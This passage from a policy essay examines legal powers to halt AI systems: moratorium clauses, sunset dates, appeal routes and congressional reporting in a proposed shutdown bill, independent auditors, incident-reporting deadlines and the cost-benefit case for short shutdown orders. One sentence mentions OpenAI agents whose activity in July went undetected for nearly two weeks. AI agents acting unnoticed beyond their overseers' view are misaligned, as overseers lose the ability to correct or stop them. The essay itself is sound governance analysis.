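An earlier bill by Sanders, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would have stopped construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium ends only when a later law "expressly terminates" it. Unlike a measure with a sunset clause, the moratorium would continue if Congress did nothing. Such a clause is less worrying in a building ban than in a shutdown power,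 because a ban gives officials few secret or arbitrary choices.

Legislators could put an expiry date on powers over AI. For example, a 2025 Senate bill to evaluate advanced AI would end its evaluation programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Quiver Quantitative.

### Who would check the orders

Under the Lieu–Moran bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to a federal appeals court if it files within 60 days of the order. This process is much better than the June order's unclear standards. But the first appeal goes to the official who made the decision, and a hospital that relied on the system could not appeal under the bill. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, which does not have to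 approve it.

A group of people could hold the power instead of one politician. A governor would find a group harder to pressure than one person, unless that governor appointed every member. The Attorney General of California's *REGULATES CERTAIN LARGE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI) COMPANIES* (2026) summarises a proposed ballot measure for a state commission of seven appointed experts. The commission could issue emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm", according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office.

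Whoever decides also needs evidence from someone other than the company or the government. The panel behind Newsom's recommendations suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to AI companies, which now hire their own. A METR staff member told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

### The danger of waiting

Supporters of early action reply that a government that waits for an undeniable emergency may be unable to restrict AI when it needs to. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that countries should build the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict AI even though they lack the political will to use them, according to openparliament.ca. Winter and Bullock (2026) make a related case in *Radical Optionality* for avoiding overregulation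 now while preparing the government to act later.

Delay is a problem in the Lieu–Moran bill, which gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July, so under this rule the Secretary might not have heard about it until almost a month after it began. California's panel would require companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours.

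Tight limits can also do harm. Gregory Schwab (2026) argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that many American states overcorrected after Covid-19 with new laws that mostly paralyse governors in a crisis instead of making them more accountable.

The length of an order matters because weak evidence can justify a short order but not a long one. Suppose that shutting down a popular model costs its users $50 million a day, and that a warning sign has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster that a shutdown would prevent. Acting on the sign is then worth $1 billion on average. A three-day shutdown would cost $150 million, so it would be worth ordering if three days were enough to investigate. A 90-day shutdown would cost $4.5 billion, and would be worth ordering only if the chance of disaster were above 4.5 per cent.

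A statute could follow the same pattern. An official could shut a system down alone for three days, a judge could extend the order to thirty, and anything longer would need a vote in the legislature. The statute should fix these limits in advance. Otherwise, an official could justify a 90-day order on a tenth of the evidence by describing the disaster as ten times larger. A second order against the same system should also require new evidence, so that an official can't extend the shutdown indefinitely by reissuing the three-day order.
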